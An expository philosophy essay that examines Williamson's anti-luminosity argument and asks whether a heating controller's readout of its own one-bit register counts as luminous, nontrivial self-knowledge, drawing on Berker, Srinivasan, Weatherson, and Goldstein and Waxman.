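# Does a Machine's Reading of Its Own Register Count as Nontrivial Self-Knowledge?

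## Luminous conditions, trivial conditions and machine states

In philosophy, self-knowledge is mostly knowledge of one's own present states, such as being in pain, feeling cold or believing that it is Tuesday. A tradition going back to Descartes holds that this knowledge is especially secure because nothing in one's own mind can stay hidden from one who looks. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2002) argues against this tradition in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, first published in 2000. He calls the supposed realm where everything is open to view a "cognitive home", and he thinks that people do not have one. His central notion is luminosity, where a condition is luminous, roughly, if anyone in it can always know that she is. Williamson argues that almost no condition is luminous, with a few trivial exceptions.

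A computer's processor keeps small pieces of data in registers, which are storage cells that a program can read and overwrite. Suppose a register holds the value 1 and the machine's own program reads it. One could conclude that the machine has perfect access to at least one fact about itself, and so does better than people do with their feelings. One could also conclude that this is no more self-knowledge than a light switch has when it is on. Which conclusion is right depends partly on what "luminous" means and partly on what "trivial" means, which has two quite different meanings in this debate.

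### Cases, conditions and being in a position to know

For Williamson, a case is a possible situation with a designated subject, referred to by "one", and a designated time, referred to by the present tense. Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, compares cases to what David Lewis, following W. V. Quine, called centred possible worlds. A centred world is a complete way for things to be, with a designated person and moment. Monday at dawn with Anna as the subject is one case, and the same dawn with Ben as the subject is another. Cases can be merely possible, but those Williamson's argument uses are ordinary and feasible.

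A condition is something that obtains or fails to obtain in each case. The condition that one feels cold obtains in a case exactly when the subject of that case feels cold at the time of that case, so it can hold for Anna at dawn and no longer hold at noon. Williamson counts conditions as identical when they obtain in just the same cases. If water is H₂O in every case, then drinking water and drinking H₂O are one condition, yet a person who has never heard of chemistry can know that she is drinking water without knowing that she is drinking H₂O. Williamson therefore speaks of the guise under which someone considers a condition, though he leaves it unstated because it is usually obvious. With machines it is useful to state the guise, because an engineer can describe the same register as holding 1 or as being at a certain voltage.

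Being in a position to know something is weaker than knowing it, since one can be in a position to know the answer to a question one has never considered. It is stronger than having the capacity to know. A person with good eyes is capable of knowing whether it is snowing in Oslo, but she is not in a position to know it from a windowless room in London. Williamson's idea, which he concedes is vague, is that no obstacle may block the path to knowing. Berker points out that the argument needs only one consequence of this idea, namely that someone who is in a position to know a thing, and has done all she is in a position to do to settle the question, knows it. Being in a position to know is also factive, meaning that one can be in a position to know only what is true.

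On page 95 of the book, Williamson defines a condition C as luminous if and only if, in every case in which C obtains, the subject is in a position to know that C obtains.

Luminosity does not require infallibility. Pain could still be luminous if a guru persuaded a person in pain that she felt nothing, or if she was too busy to notice it, so long as she could correct the mistake or oversight. A condition can also be luminous when its absence is not. If one is always in a position to know that one is awake when one is awake, it does not follow that one is always in a position to know that one is not awake when one is asleep. Likewise, the claim that a register's holding 1 is luminous is separate from the claim that its holding 0 is luminous, even though a one-bit register has no third value.

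Williamson points out that some primitive creatures may feel pain but have no concepts, and it is hard to see how they could be in a position to know that they feel it. He allows that a defender of luminosity could exclude such creatures by stipulating that the subject of a case must have concepts. This stipulation makes no difference for human beings, but it might settle the matter for a thermostat from the start, by leaving no cases with a thermostat as their subject.

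### The cold morning

Williamson applies the definition to the condition that one feels cold, which he thinks has about as good a chance of being luminous as any non-trivial condition. In his example, a woman feels freezing when she wakes at dawn and hot by noon. She warms up so slowly that she notices no difference between one millisecond and the next. All morning she considers only whether she feels cold. At first she answers with a firm yes, later she says it is hard to tell, then she starts to say no, and by noon her no is firm.

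Now divide the morning into steps of one millisecond, numbered from 0 at dawn to n at noon. If dawn comes six hours before noon, n is 21.6 million. Each step is a case, with the woman as its subject. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument as four claims, which go into plain words like this:

- LUM: if she feels cold at step i, then she knows at step i that she feels cold.
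- MAR: if she knows at step i that she feels cold, then she feels cold at step i + 1.
- BEG: she feels cold at step 0.
- END: she does not feel cold at step n.

LUM applies the luminosity assumption to this morning. Luminosity implies only that she is in a position to know, but she is doing everything she can to settle the question, so she knows whatever she is in a position to know about it. MAR is the margin-for-error premise. BEG and END are part of the story.

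The contradiction comes from repeating one short argument. She feels cold at step 0 (BEG), so she knows at step 0 that she feels cold (LUM), and so she feels cold at step 1 (MAR). The same reasoning then shows that she feels cold at step 2, and so on up to step n, which is noon, when she feels hot. The four claims therefore cannot all be true. BEG and END are true in the story, so at least one of MAR and LUM must be false. Williamson rejects LUM, so on his view she feels cold at some point in the morning without being in a position to know it.

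The support for MAR comes from safety, the requirement that a belief counts as knowledge only if one does not believe falsely in similar cases. It also comes from a stronger form, confidence safety, which also requires that one not be almost as confident in similar cases where the belief is false. The woman's confidence hardly drops from one step to the next and rests on nearly the same basis. So if she had stopped feeling cold at step i + 1, she would still be almost as confident then that she felt cold, and her belief at step i would be too unreliable to be knowledge.

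Philosophers still dispute that premise. De Rizzo (2025), for instance, disputes it in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, where the condition in question is a belief. Another worry about the argument is easier to set aside, namely that nobody can settle a question in a millisecond. Berker replies that we can lengthen each step and keep the same number of steps, so that the warming takes more than a morning.

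The other is that the argument looks like a sorites, the puzzle in which a man with no hair is bald, one extra hair never makes the difference, and so everybody is bald. But the sorites premise passes directly from "bald" to "bald", whereas MAR passes from "knows that she feels cold" to "feels cold". Weatherson (2004) observes in *Luminous Margins* that the steps connect only if LUM takes us back from "feels cold" to "knows that she feels cold". A small version of a model that Williamson uses shows this. In a morning of eleven steps, 0 to 10, the woman feels cold from step 0 to step 6 and knows that she feels cold from step 0 to step 5. MAR is true at every step, because the last step at which she knows is 5, and at step 6 she still feels cold. BEG and END are also true. LUM fails, but only at step 6, so MAR, BEG and END are consistent with one another. The sorites has no such model, because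 its starting point and the premise about single hairs are enough to entail that everybody is bald.

The model also shows that the argument requires little ignorance. For most of the morning the woman may know how she feels. She fails to know only when she feels cold but there is a very similar case in which she no longer does. Weatherson identifies three things that cannot all hold: a gradual series of cases leading out of the condition, the luminosity of the condition, and a safety rule requiring that whatever one can know also holds in all very similar cases. The argument can therefore be used against any condition with such a series. Williamson extends it to pain, which can subside by degrees, to the way things look, and to sameness of meaning, since synonyms can drift apart in meaning. He also extends it to knowledge itself, which one can lose little by little, so a person can know something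 without being in a position to know that she knows it.

### The conditions that Williamson exempts

The argument needs a condition that holds at one end of a series and not at the other. It does not apply where no such series exists, and Williamson goes through these exceptions on pages 107 to 109.

A condition that obtains in no case is automatically luminous, because the definition concerns only cases in which the condition obtains.

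He is more careful about a condition that obtains in every case. It is luminous if one considers it under the guise of a simple tautology and the cases include only subjects who have the concepts to formulate that tautology. Under other guises it need not be luminous. For example, an unproved theorem of mathematics holds in every case, but nobody is in a position to know it. He mentions the conditions that one exists and that one thinks as ones that might obtain in every case, if one understands "case" narrowly enough. The condition that one is thinking about one's existence does not, since people do that only now and then.

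An eternal condition always obtains if it ever does, such as the condition that one felt cold at midnight on New Year's Eve 1999. Nobody can pass from cases in which such a condition obtains to cases in which it does not, so the cold-morning argument does not apply. An eternal condition may still fail to be luminous, because a woman who felt cold that night may forget it and no longer be in a position to know that the condition obtains. On Williamson's account, an eternal condition can be luminous only if nobody who is in a position to know that it obtains can lose that position. His one candidate is the condition of being a particular person S, supposing that S is always in a position to know that she is S (which does not require her to know her own name). He wonders whether a science-fiction story in which S gradually replaces somebody else might defeat even this candidate, but he does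 not settle the question.

Summaries of the argument often omit the last exception. An example is the condition that one is entertaining the proposition that it is raining. To consider whether one is in this condition, under that description, is already to entertain the proposition. So, unlike the woman who gradually stopped feeling cold, one cannot gradually leave the condition while still considering whether one is in it. The argument therefore does not rule out that the condition is luminous. Williamson calls such examples a very minor limitation. He conjectures that the argument covers everything else it should, so that a condition is not luminous if one can move gradually between cases in which it obtains and cases in which it does not, while considering it throughout.

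He calls any luminous conditions that survive his argument "curiosities", remote from people's ordinary interests. The remark is partly about which conditions survive and partly about how much they matter.

### Two senses of "trivial"

Most of the literature takes "trivial" in the first of these ways. Berker describes Williamson's trivial conditions as those that obtain in every case or in none, which I will call constant conditions. Whether a condition is constant depends on which cases it obtains in, and one can often work this out without knowing anything about minds.

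But "trivial" also has another use. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, reports Williamson's thesis as the claim that there are no "significant and non-trivial" luminous conditions, where "significant" adds a further restriction. The condition of entertaining the thought that it is raining is not constant, since people entertain that thought only sometimes, yet Williamson sets it aside as a curiosity. If he is entitled to, it must be because knowing that one is in this condition amounts to very little.

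In this section, a condition is insubstantial if it varies between cases but knowing that it obtains either is no achievement or tells the knower nothing useful. Srinivasan describes a family of views on which a person's knowledge of her own feelings is "no cognitive achievement", because it follows from the concept of a feeling that its owner can know about it. On her account, Williamson thinks that any knowledge worth the name involves some achievement, and she suspects that the two sides may partly be disagreeing about a word.

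Knowledge can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. Knowing that one is in pain, for example, may take no skill and still be about the most useful thing one knows that day. So showing that a piece of knowledge takes no skill does not show that it is useless, and anyone who calls a luminous condition insubstantial should say which they mean.

### The heating controller

We need a way to describe a machine's states before we can say what it would have to know about itself. *What is a digital state?* (Müller, 2013) uses three levels of description: physical, syntactic and semantic. Physically, a register cell is a circuit at some voltage, and voltages vary continuously. Müller notes that a transistor can be clearly "on", clearly "off" or on the borderline, and that computers work because engineers build them from parts that seldom get stuck there. Syntactically, the cell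 is in one of two types of state, 0 or 1, and it does not matter which exact voltage realises the type, just as swapping one white bishop for another does not change a chess position. Semantically, the state stands for something.

Müller proposes that a state is digital if it is a token of a type that serves a function for the system, typically that of representing something. For the question about registers, it helps to leave representation out at first. A syntactic state is therefore defined here as a machine state identified by its form and its role in the program, without reference to what it stands for. The state's content is what it stands for, if anything.

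A simple heating controller has a temperature sensor, a one-bit register R and a work register W. The program sets R to 1 while the sensor's reading is under 18 °C and to 0 otherwise. It copies the value of R into W and then reaches a branch, where it runs the furnace if W holds 1 and does not if W holds 0. A readout is the operation by which a program takes a register's value and uses it. Here, the readout of R consists of the copy and the branch. The following example shows a single pass through the program on a cooling evening, with invented temperatures.

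| Moment | Sensor reading | R | W | Furnace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the temperature drops | 18.4 °C | 0 | 0 | off |
| The program sets R | 17.9 °C | 1 | 0 | off |
| The program copies R into W | 17.9 °C | 1 | 1 | off |
| The program takes the branch | 17.9 °C | 1 | 1 | on |

On the second line, R holds 1 and nothing downstream of R has changed yet. "R holds 1" describes a syntactic state, while "The room is under 18 °C" describes the room. If the sensor were broken, R could hold 1 even when the room was not under 18 °C.

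In Williamson's terms, the candidate for luminosity is the condition that one's register R holds 1, where "one" is the controller. His examples all concern people, so this extends his vocabulary beyond his own use, and whether a controller can be the subject of a case is one of the things in dispute. If it can, the condition is not constant, because it obtains in some cases and fails in others. For example, R holds 1 at six on a winter morning, when the sensor reads 15 °C, and 0 at noon, when the sensor reads 21 °C.

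This condition is easy to confuse with constant ones. The condition that R holds either 0 or 1 obtains in every case where the controller is working, and the condition that R holds both at once obtains in no case. If the claim about self-knowledge concerned either of these, Williamson could accept it without weakening his position.

The other exemptions do not obviously help either. The condition that R holds 1 is not eternal, because the program resets R when the room warms up. That R held 1 at midnight on New Year's Eve is eternal, but once the program has overwritten R and kept no log, the controller cannot recover the fact, much like the woman who forgot that she was cold. The condition that R holds 1 also seems unlike entertaining the thought of rain. The program runs the same test whether R holds 1 or 0, so if the controller considers the condition at all, it can do so when the condition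 does not obtain.

So anyone who dismisses the register as a trivial exception has to mean that the condition is insubstantial, and has to argue for that. Calling it an exception also assumes that the condition is luminous, which would require the controller to be in a position to know that R holds 1 in every case where it does, including the moment on the second line of the table.

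## The view that the register state is luminous and not trivial

On the second line of the controller's table, R has just changed to 1 while W still holds 0. Someone who thinks that R's holding 1 is luminous can accept this, because luminosity requires only that the controller be in a position to know that R holds 1. On this view, the controller is in that position because the next instruction will copy 1 into W while R still holds 1. The old 0 in W is like the mistake of the woman whom a guru persuaded that she was not in pain, because the subject can correct it.

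The case for luminosity starts from the exactness of the readout. Whenever R holds 1, a copy of R gives 1, and at no point in the morning is the value hard to determine. The condition is also not trivial, because R does not always hold 1. Philosophers developed the relevant arguments for feelings, glasses and candles, and applying them to a register goes beyond what any of those philosophers claims.

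The view assumes that the controller can have beliefs, so that W's holding 1 when the program reaches the branch counts as the controller's believing that R holds 1. Williamson's account gives this some support, since he holds that one believes something outright when one is willing to use it as a premise in practical reasoning. The branch that runs the furnace is about the simplest practical reasoning there could be. The view also assumes that the cases include only controllers that run this program and whose parts work, because a machine that never reads its register is in no position to know what the register holds. Both assumptions are open to attack, but granting them for now lets us see how far exactness supports the view.

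### The argument on the controller's morning

Let the room warm from 15 °C at six in the morning to 21 °C at noon, while the program runs once a second. That makes 21,600 ticks, numbered from 0 to 21,599. The sensor reading reaches 18 °C at tick 9,000, which is half past eight, and the program then changes R from 1 to 0. Until then the reading rises by about a third of a thousandth of a degree per tick. Let each case be the moment in a tick when the program reaches the branch, so that it has already copied R into W. The four claims from the cold morning become:

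- LUM: if R holds 1 at tick i, then the controller knows at tick i that R holds 1.
- MAR: if the controller knows at tick i that R holds 1, then R holds 1 at tick i + 1.
- BEG: R holds 1 at tick 0.
- END: R does not hold 1 at tick 21,599.

These cannot all be true, for the same reason as before, but here we can look up where the chain would have to break. The next table assumes LUM and an imaginary sensor finer than any real thermostat needs.

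| Tick | Sensor reading | R | W at the branch | R at the next tick | MAR at this tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,998 | 17.9993 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 | true |
| 8,999 | 17.9997 °C | 1 | 1 | 0 | false |
| 9,000 | 18.0000 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| 9,001 | 18.0002 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |

From tick 9,000 on, the controller no longer knows that R holds 1, so MAR is true only because its "if" part is false. MAR fails at exactly one tick, which is enough to stop the contradiction.

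The table shows that LUM, BEG and END are consistent once MAR is dropped. It doesn't refute anyone who rejects LUM, because it assumes that the controller knows at tick 8,999. But anyone who sides with Williamson needs a reason to deny that knowledge. In the woman's case, his reason was that a moment later she would be almost as confident but wrong, whereas at tick 9,000, W holds 0.

The closest published parallel is an example in Puczyłowski's *A Remark on Luminosity* (2014). Someone with accurate measuring tools watches a candle burn down and asks whether it is "tall*", meaning taller than half its initial length. In one millisecond she correctly finds that it is, and in the next she correctly finds that it is not. Puczyłowski thinks it would be absurd to deny that she knew the candle was tall* just because it stopped being tall* so soon after, and he concludes that the margin-for-error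 premise is the one to give up.

He suspects that the trouble with "feels cold" is its vagueness, and that sharp words might pick out luminous conditions. But vagueness doesn't seem to be the trouble. Srinivasan points out that the argument works just as well with a sharp border, for example if feeling cold meant having at least 100 units of some sensation and the woman had exactly 100. Berker, who defends luminosity, agrees that the argument succeeds for the condition that the temperature outside is below a given number of degrees, which is also sharp. People sense temperature inexactly, so even someone who stopped believing at the right instant would have done so by luck. Puczyłowski's watcher doesn't depend on luck in this way because her tools are accurate, and the controller doesn't because of the copy.

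The copy works equally well for both values, so if the two assumptions hold, the controller can always know whether R holds 1. The paper *Anti-luminosity* criticizes Williamson's argument but still claims a simple refutation of the idea that people always know whether they feel cold.

### From safety to the margin-for-error premise

Whether exactness protects the controller depends on why we should believe MAR. Srinivasan finds two derivations of it in Williamson. The first uses safety, the principle that a false belief in a similar case counts against knowledge. Suppose someone looks through a window and correctly believes that it is raining, but a prankster has put a screen outside that shows a film of rain. She doesn't know that it is raining, because she would have believed it even if the rain had stopped a moment ago.

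Safety alone does not imply MAR. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the same step at which she stops feeling cold, she has no false belief at that step, so safety is not violated. Berker considers adding the premise that if she believes she feels cold at one step, she believes it at the next. Together with safety, this premise does imply MAR, but it is a sorites premise. Applied at every step from dawn, it implies that she still believes she feels cold at noon.

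Srinivasan assumes, more weakly, that if the woman believes at step i that she feels cold, then there is a sufficiently similar possible case in which her feelings are just as they are at step i + 1 and she believes that she feels cold. This case need not be the actual step i + 1. Suppose the woman knows at step i that she feels cold. Then she believes it, so there is such a case. By safety, her belief in that case is true. Her feelings there are the same as at step i + 1, so she also feels cold at step i + 1, as MAR requires.

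Srinivasan supports the extra assumption with a claim about people. If someone looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks that it holds a lot of marbles, then she is disposed to think the same about a jar of 999 marbles in the same light, even if on some occasion she does not. Berker had objected that applying such a premise repeatedly implies that there could be a person who feels extremely hot and believes that she feels cold, which he doubts. Srinivasan replies that small differences add up over many steps, so this person may be very unlike the woman by the window. She might, for instance, have undergone long psychological priming.

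For the controller, the extra assumption would require a sufficiently similar possible case in which R holds 0 and W holds 1 at the branch. A working controller has no such case, because copying a 0 gives a 0. It has no tendency, however slight, to go on believing that R holds 1 after R has changed, so people's coarse dispositions don't carry over to it. A broken copy instruction would supply the missing case, but whether faults count as similar cases is a real and separate question.

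Srinivasan's own account lets the defender deny that ticks 8,999 and 9,000 are similar, even though the room warms by less than a thousandth of a degree between them. She says that if someone totally lacks the disposition to believe the same thing in two situations, this is part of what makes them not very similar. She also reports the philosopher Stewart Cohen's charge that Williamson's argument is circular, because we have to judge which cases are similar partly by judging what the subject knows. She replies that the circle would bother only someone already willing to call two adjacent milliseconds of the cold morning dissimilar, which would be a strange thing to say. But it is not strange to call the two ticks dissimilar, because the only feature of the world that the copy responds to is the value of R, and that value changes as much as it can between them.

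Tick 9,000 raises a harder problem. The program sets R to 0 before copying R into W, so for an instant R holds 0 while W still holds the 1 from tick 8,999. If W's holding 1 is a belief, it is false at that instant, and it is extremely close to the controller's true belief one tick earlier. The belief at tick 8,999 would then fail the safety condition and not count as knowledge, and the defender could no longer claim exactness.

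The defender can answer by relying on Williamson's link between belief and reasoning. W counts as a belief when the program uses it, and nothing uses W in that instant. The furnace is still running because of the branch at tick 8,999. An engineer could also remove the gap by having the program branch on R directly, but then there would be no separate record that R holds 1, and it would be less clear that the controller believes anything about R. The answer seems good enough, but it shows that "exact readout" is true only of the moments when the program uses the value.

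### Which kind of safety?

Weatherson distinguishes versions of safety in a way that explains why the controller slips through. Suppose that Mr Davis guesses correctly that 193 plus 245 is 438. He does not know it, and safety is supposed to explain why. What Weatherson calls content-safety cannot explain this, because it requires only that what Mr Davis believes be true in all similar cases, and a truth of arithmetic is true in every case. Weatherson prefers belief-safety, which requires that the belief itself, understood as the part of Mr Davis's brain that constitutes it, be true in all similar cases. That part of his brain could easily have held the false belief that the sum is 338. A third version, mechanism-safety, which Weatherson takes from Mark Sainsbury, requires that whatever produced the belief produce true beliefs in all similar cases.

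Only content-safety gives MAR directly, and it is the version that fails with lucky guesses. Weatherson avoids Williamson's argument in the case of feelings by supposing that Mr Davis's feeling cold is itself the belief that he feels cold, so that when the feeling stops, the belief stops or changes into a true one. He calls such states self-presenting. He thinks there are few of them, and that for all other states a belief can satisfy belief-safety or mechanism-safety only if it also satisfies content-safety, so Williamson's argument works for those states.

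The controller seems to be an exception. R and W are different stores, so R's holding 1 is not the belief that R holds 1. Content-safety fails at tick 8,999, because R holds 0 one tick later. But mechanism-safety holds, because the mechanism that copies 1 into W at tick 8,999 copies 0 into W at tick 9,000, and both copies are correct. Weatherson was discussing conditions that are physically and psychologically feasible for people, so the controller does not show that he was wrong. It does suggest that a machine can have an ordinary causal link between a state and a record of that state and still avoid the argument.

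Berker would find this surprising. He thinks that if we knew our own minds by "inner perception", as if with an eye turned inward, it would be a miracle if our beliefs about our feelings always matched the feelings, because an inner eye would be inexact, as eyes are. He therefore rests the defence of luminosity on the possibility of a constitutive connection, in which it is part of what feeling cold is, or part of what believing that one feels cold is, that the two go together. The weakest version he needs is that someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold believes that she does only if she does. The controller's readout is much more like the inner eye, but the match between R and W is no miracle, because somebody designed the circuit to produce it.

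A condition can escape an argument against luminosity without being luminous. *Luminosity Everywhere* (2006), a philosophical blog post, claims that Williamson's argument fails even for the condition that it is raining outside, which obviously isn't luminous. So the defender also needs the claim that the controller can get a correct and safe reading of R whenever R holds 1.

### Confidence safety and the missing 79%

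Williamson's second derivation is meant to work even if there is a constitutive connection between feeling cold and believing that one does. It uses confidence safety, on which being almost as confident of a falsehood in a similar case rules out knowledge. The extra assumption is now that if the woman has confidence c at step i that she feels cold, there is a similar possible case in which she has the feelings of step i + 1 and her confidence is at most slightly lower than c. MAR follows as before, except that the woman only has to go on almost believing that she feels cold.

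Berker thinks that confidence safety is too strong a requirement. He measures feelings of cold in invented units called freezons, which fall from +50 at dawn to −50 at noon. The woman's confidence falls from 1 to 0 over the same period, so that confidence c always goes with a feeling of 100c − 50 freezons. She believes that she feels cold when her confidence is above 0.8, and she does feel cold above 30 freezons, so the belief and the feeling end at the same moment. At the last step of feeling cold she might be at 30.1 freezons with confidence 0.801, and at the next step at 29.9 with confidence 0.799. Confidence safety implies that she did not know she felt cold at the earlier step. Berker calls this charge of unreliability "daft", because her confidence follows her feeling perfectly.

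Srinivasan denies that this is perfect. Her example is Henry, who watches a glass fill with water. His confidence that it is at least half full equals the fraction that is full, so when the glass is a fifth full, he is 20% confident that it is at least half full, although anybody can see that it isn't. Henry believes that the glass is at least half full once his confidence reaches 50%, so his belief is always right, but he is a poor judge of how full the glass is.

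Henrietta is a better judge. She watches glasses drain, and she believes something once she is 80% confident of it. Her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near 0% until just before the halfway point, then climbs steeply to 80% exactly when the glass is half empty. Just before that, she is 79% confident that it is at least half empty, which is false. Srinivasan thinks this prevents her from knowing, a moment later, that the glass is half empty. If confidence is a readiness to rely on something, then a person who is 79% confident and has several separate decisions to make would act on the falsehood in some of them. Srinivasan finds it natural to say that Mirra lacks knowledge too. Mirra is 70% confident that a row of real barns is a row of barns, and 69% confident that the row of fakes behind it is.

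Berker anticipated a version of this reply. Suppose the ideal is to be certain up to the cutoff and to have zero confidence right after it, and someone departs from this only very slightly, with confidence that falls steeply but continuously. She is surely reliable enough to know all the way to the cutoff. Yet if the steps are short enough, her confidence is nearly equal on the two sides of the cutoff, so confidence safety implies that she does not know at the last step before it. Only a discontinuous jump in confidence would satisfy confidence safety. Berker compares this case to a warning light that turns red when a room gets too warm. People are right to rely on such lights, even though no real light changes colour in a discontinuous jump at the exact instant. He adds that physical systems rarely, if ever, show discontinuities at the macroscopic level.

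Srinivasan accepts the remark about physical systems but draws the opposite conclusion. She concedes that if Henrietta's confidence did jump from 0% to 80% at the moment the glass became half empty, all of her beliefs about this would be safe in both senses, and the glass's being at least half empty would be luminous for her. The jump need not start from 0%. In a note, Srinivasan adds that confidence may change gradually on either side of the cutoff, as long as it jumps at the cutoff itself, both in the actual case and in very similar ones. But she argues that people are physical systems that don't work like this, so hardly anything is luminous for us.

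The controller appears to work like this. Its confidence that R holds 1, in Williamson's sense of how much it relies on this, is complete at tick 8,999 and zero at tick 9,000. The branch either runs the furnace or doesn't, and the program has no setting in which W is partway to 1. So the controller is a version of Henrietta that could be built, whereas Srinivasan treats her as a bare possibility.

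Confidence safety does not require the voltage in a register's cell to jump, so it doesn't matter that the voltage passes through intermediate values as the cell switches. It requires that there be no similar case in which the controller relies slightly less on R's holding 1 while R does not hold 1. The program copies R after the cell has settled, so no branch ever depends on a half-switched value. Berker's method of choosing shorter and shorter steps does find instants in the middle of the switch, but the program doesn't use R then. The "rarely" in the remark about discontinuity may be right about skin, weather and warning lights, but engineers build digital circuits so that the parts a program can read change in jumps.

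The second derivation does not threaten the defender's view, whether Berker or Srinivasan is right. If Berker is right, knowledge does not require confidence safety, and if Srinivasan is right, it does, but the controller meets the requirement. This defense covers only R. The controller relies on a sensor to tell whether the room is under 18 °C, and Berker's verdict about outside temperature applies there.

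### Confidence as a chance of relying

Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, define a person's confidence in something as the objective chance that she relies on it in nearby possible worlds. This can differ a lot from how probable she thinks it is. In their example, adapted from Williamson, Billy knows that a bag holds 99 red balls and one black one, and a cheap ticket pays $1,000 if the ball drawn is black. He thinks the ball is 99% likely to be red, but he buys the ticket in every nearby world. He therefore never relies on the ball being red, so his confidence that it will be red is 0.

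They then say that an ideally reliable person would, in each nearby world, rely on a claim exactly when it is true there, so her confidence in the claim is the chance that it is true in the nearby worlds. Suppose that coldness runs from 0 to 1, that one feels cold above 0.6, that worlds within 0.2 of one's own are nearby and equally likely, and that outright confidence requires more than 0.6. Their formula then gives the following numbers.

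| Degree of coldness | Feels cold? | Ideal confidence that she feels cold | Outright confident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | yes | 0.625 | yes |
| 0.62 | yes | 0.55 | no |
| 0.59 | no | 0.475 | no |

At 0.65, for example, the nearby worlds run from 0.45 to 0.85, and the ones above 0.6 make up 0.25 out of 0.40.

The first and last rows pose a problem for confidence safety. Goldstein and Waxman hold that an ideally reliable person who is outright confident of a truth knows it, so she knows at 0.65 that she feels cold. They assume for simplicity that the limits for similar confidence and for nearby coldness are the same, so her confidence at 0.59, which is 0.15 lower, counts as similar. But she does not feel cold at 0.59, so confidence safety implies that she can't know at 0.65 that she feels cold. The conflict disappears with some other numbers, such as a cutoff of 0.7 and nearby worlds within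 0.1. Goldstein and Waxman think it implausible that the numbers would avoid the conflict for every mental state that can change by degrees.

The best reply for a defender of confidence safety is to deny that ideal reliability is enough for knowledge, and to say that at 0.65 the woman is as reliable as anyone could be but still too near the edge to know. This is consistent, but it weakens the case for confidence safety. The reason for believing in confidence safety was that knowledge requires reliability, and it is awkward to keep confidence safety after admitting that a perfectly reliable person can fail to meet it.

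However, giving up confidence safety does not save luminosity, as the middle row of the table shows. At 0.62 the ideally reliable woman feels cold but is not outright confident that she does, so if knowledge requires outright confidence, she doesn't know it. Goldstein and Waxman thus have an argument against luminosity that uses no safety premise, and it is a stronger objection in the controller's case than the original argument. Suppose that the worlds near tick 8,999 are those in which the room is within a hundredth of a degree of its actual temperature. In about half of them the sensor reads 18 °C or more, R holds 0, and the controller does not rely on R's holding 1. Its confidence that R holds 1 is then about a half, even though W holds 1. The jump between 1 and 0 does not help, because confidence is now an average over worlds on both sides of it.

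The defender has to dispute which worlds are nearby. Goldstein and Waxman explain nearness in terms of what the subject cannot tell apart, and in Billy's case they count only worlds with the same mixture of balls, since he is certain of the mixture. By that standard, a world in which R holds 0 is not near tick 8,999, because the readout never confuses the two values. In every nearby world, R holds 1 and the controller relies on it, so the controller's confidence is 1. Their own model gives this result if one measures distance by R's value, because the only possible values, 0 and 1, are more than half a unit apart.

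The defender can specify the nearby worlds without using the word "knows". An engineer can put 0 and 1 into R, watch what arrives in W, and so find out what the controller can tell apart. The same sort of test would show that the woman confuses neighbouring degrees of cold. This makes the reply fairly convincing against the objection that it simply picks the nearby worlds so that the controller comes out right, provided that nearness is about telling cases apart and not about physical distance. It also avoids a related problem. Goldstein and Waxman warn that if nearby worlds were defined as those consistent with what a person knows, safety would hold automatically and explain nothing.

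A defender who loses the argument about nearness could still claim a weaker property. Berker calls a condition lustrous if, whenever it obtains, one is in a position to justifiably believe that it does. Justified beliefs can be false, so they need not be safe, and Williamson's argument does not apply to lustrousness. It is doubtful that this would help the controller much, since it is hard to say what, apart from W's reliability, would justify its holding 1.

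### Counterexample or out of scope

Berker thinks a possible being with the right confidence profile is enough to show that confidence safety is false, but Srinivasan thinks such exotic beings are irrelevant when the question is luminosity. Williamson says that the cases his argument needs are "physically and psychologically feasible", which Srinivasan takes to mean feasible for creatures like us. On her reading, the argument was always compatible with possible creatures for whom feeling cold is luminous. She says we should care about whether *we* are luminous.

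The controller is awkward to set aside in this way because it is physically feasible, as household thermostats show. Whether it is psychologically feasible is less clear, since it may have no psychology.

If we read Srinivasan's restriction as one on cases, so that only cases with human-like subjects count, then the condition that one's register R holds 1 obtains in no case, because people have no registers. The condition would then be constant, and so one of Williamson's trivial exceptions. But it would be trivial only because the restriction leaves out every subject that could be in it. The same restriction would make it trivial that a bat can know what its own echolocation is like.

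The restriction to people is better read as a limit on the conclusion. Williamson's argument then supports the claim that almost nothing is luminous for people, but it implies nothing about other subjects. The controller is therefore not a counterexample to that claim, and the claim gives no reason to deny that the controller's register state is luminous.

If the controller is a subject, the unrestricted claim that almost no condition is luminous for any subject looks false, since every register that a working program reads would supply another luminous condition. But only this summary would be at fault, not the argument behind it. Williamson's conjecture covers only conditions that one can leave *gradually*, and R does not change gradually, even though the room warms gradually.

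Srinivasan restricted the debate because people have most reason to care about themselves. That restriction doesn't settle whether a controller knows what its register holds, which depends on whether the controller meets the definition of luminosity. The readout is evidence that it does, but only under the assumption that excludes every controller with a faulty copy or no copy.

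## The view that the register state is luminous only by definition

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have ascribed knowledge to parts of machines under a definition that does not require belief. On this definition, a short proof shows that "my register R holds 1" is luminous for the component that contains R. The proof needs no copy in W and no assumption that rules out faulty controllers, so a defender of the controller might prefer it to the argument from exactness. The view in this section accepts the proof but holds that it settles nothing about self-knowledge, because the definition already ties what a component knows to its state.

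### Knowledge without belief

In a distributed system, processors with separate memories work together by sending messages. Each processor can act only on information that has reached it, so designers often talk about what a processor "knows". In a typical example from Halpern and Moses (1990), *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a sender that receives an acknowledgement knows that the packet has arrived, so it can discard that packet and send the next one. Formal proofs about such systems usually left knowledge out, which made them hard to follow. Halpern and Moses wanted a definition of knowledge that proofs could use. They required that a processor know only what is true, and that its knowledge depend only on its local history, meaning the information it started with and the events it has observed since.

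*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues 1995) gives such a definition. A global state consists of every component's local state at a given moment and the state of the environment, which is everything else that matters. A run is one way the global state can change over time, and a system is the set of its possible runs. Component i knows that p in a global state exactly when p holds in every global state of the system in which i has the same local state.

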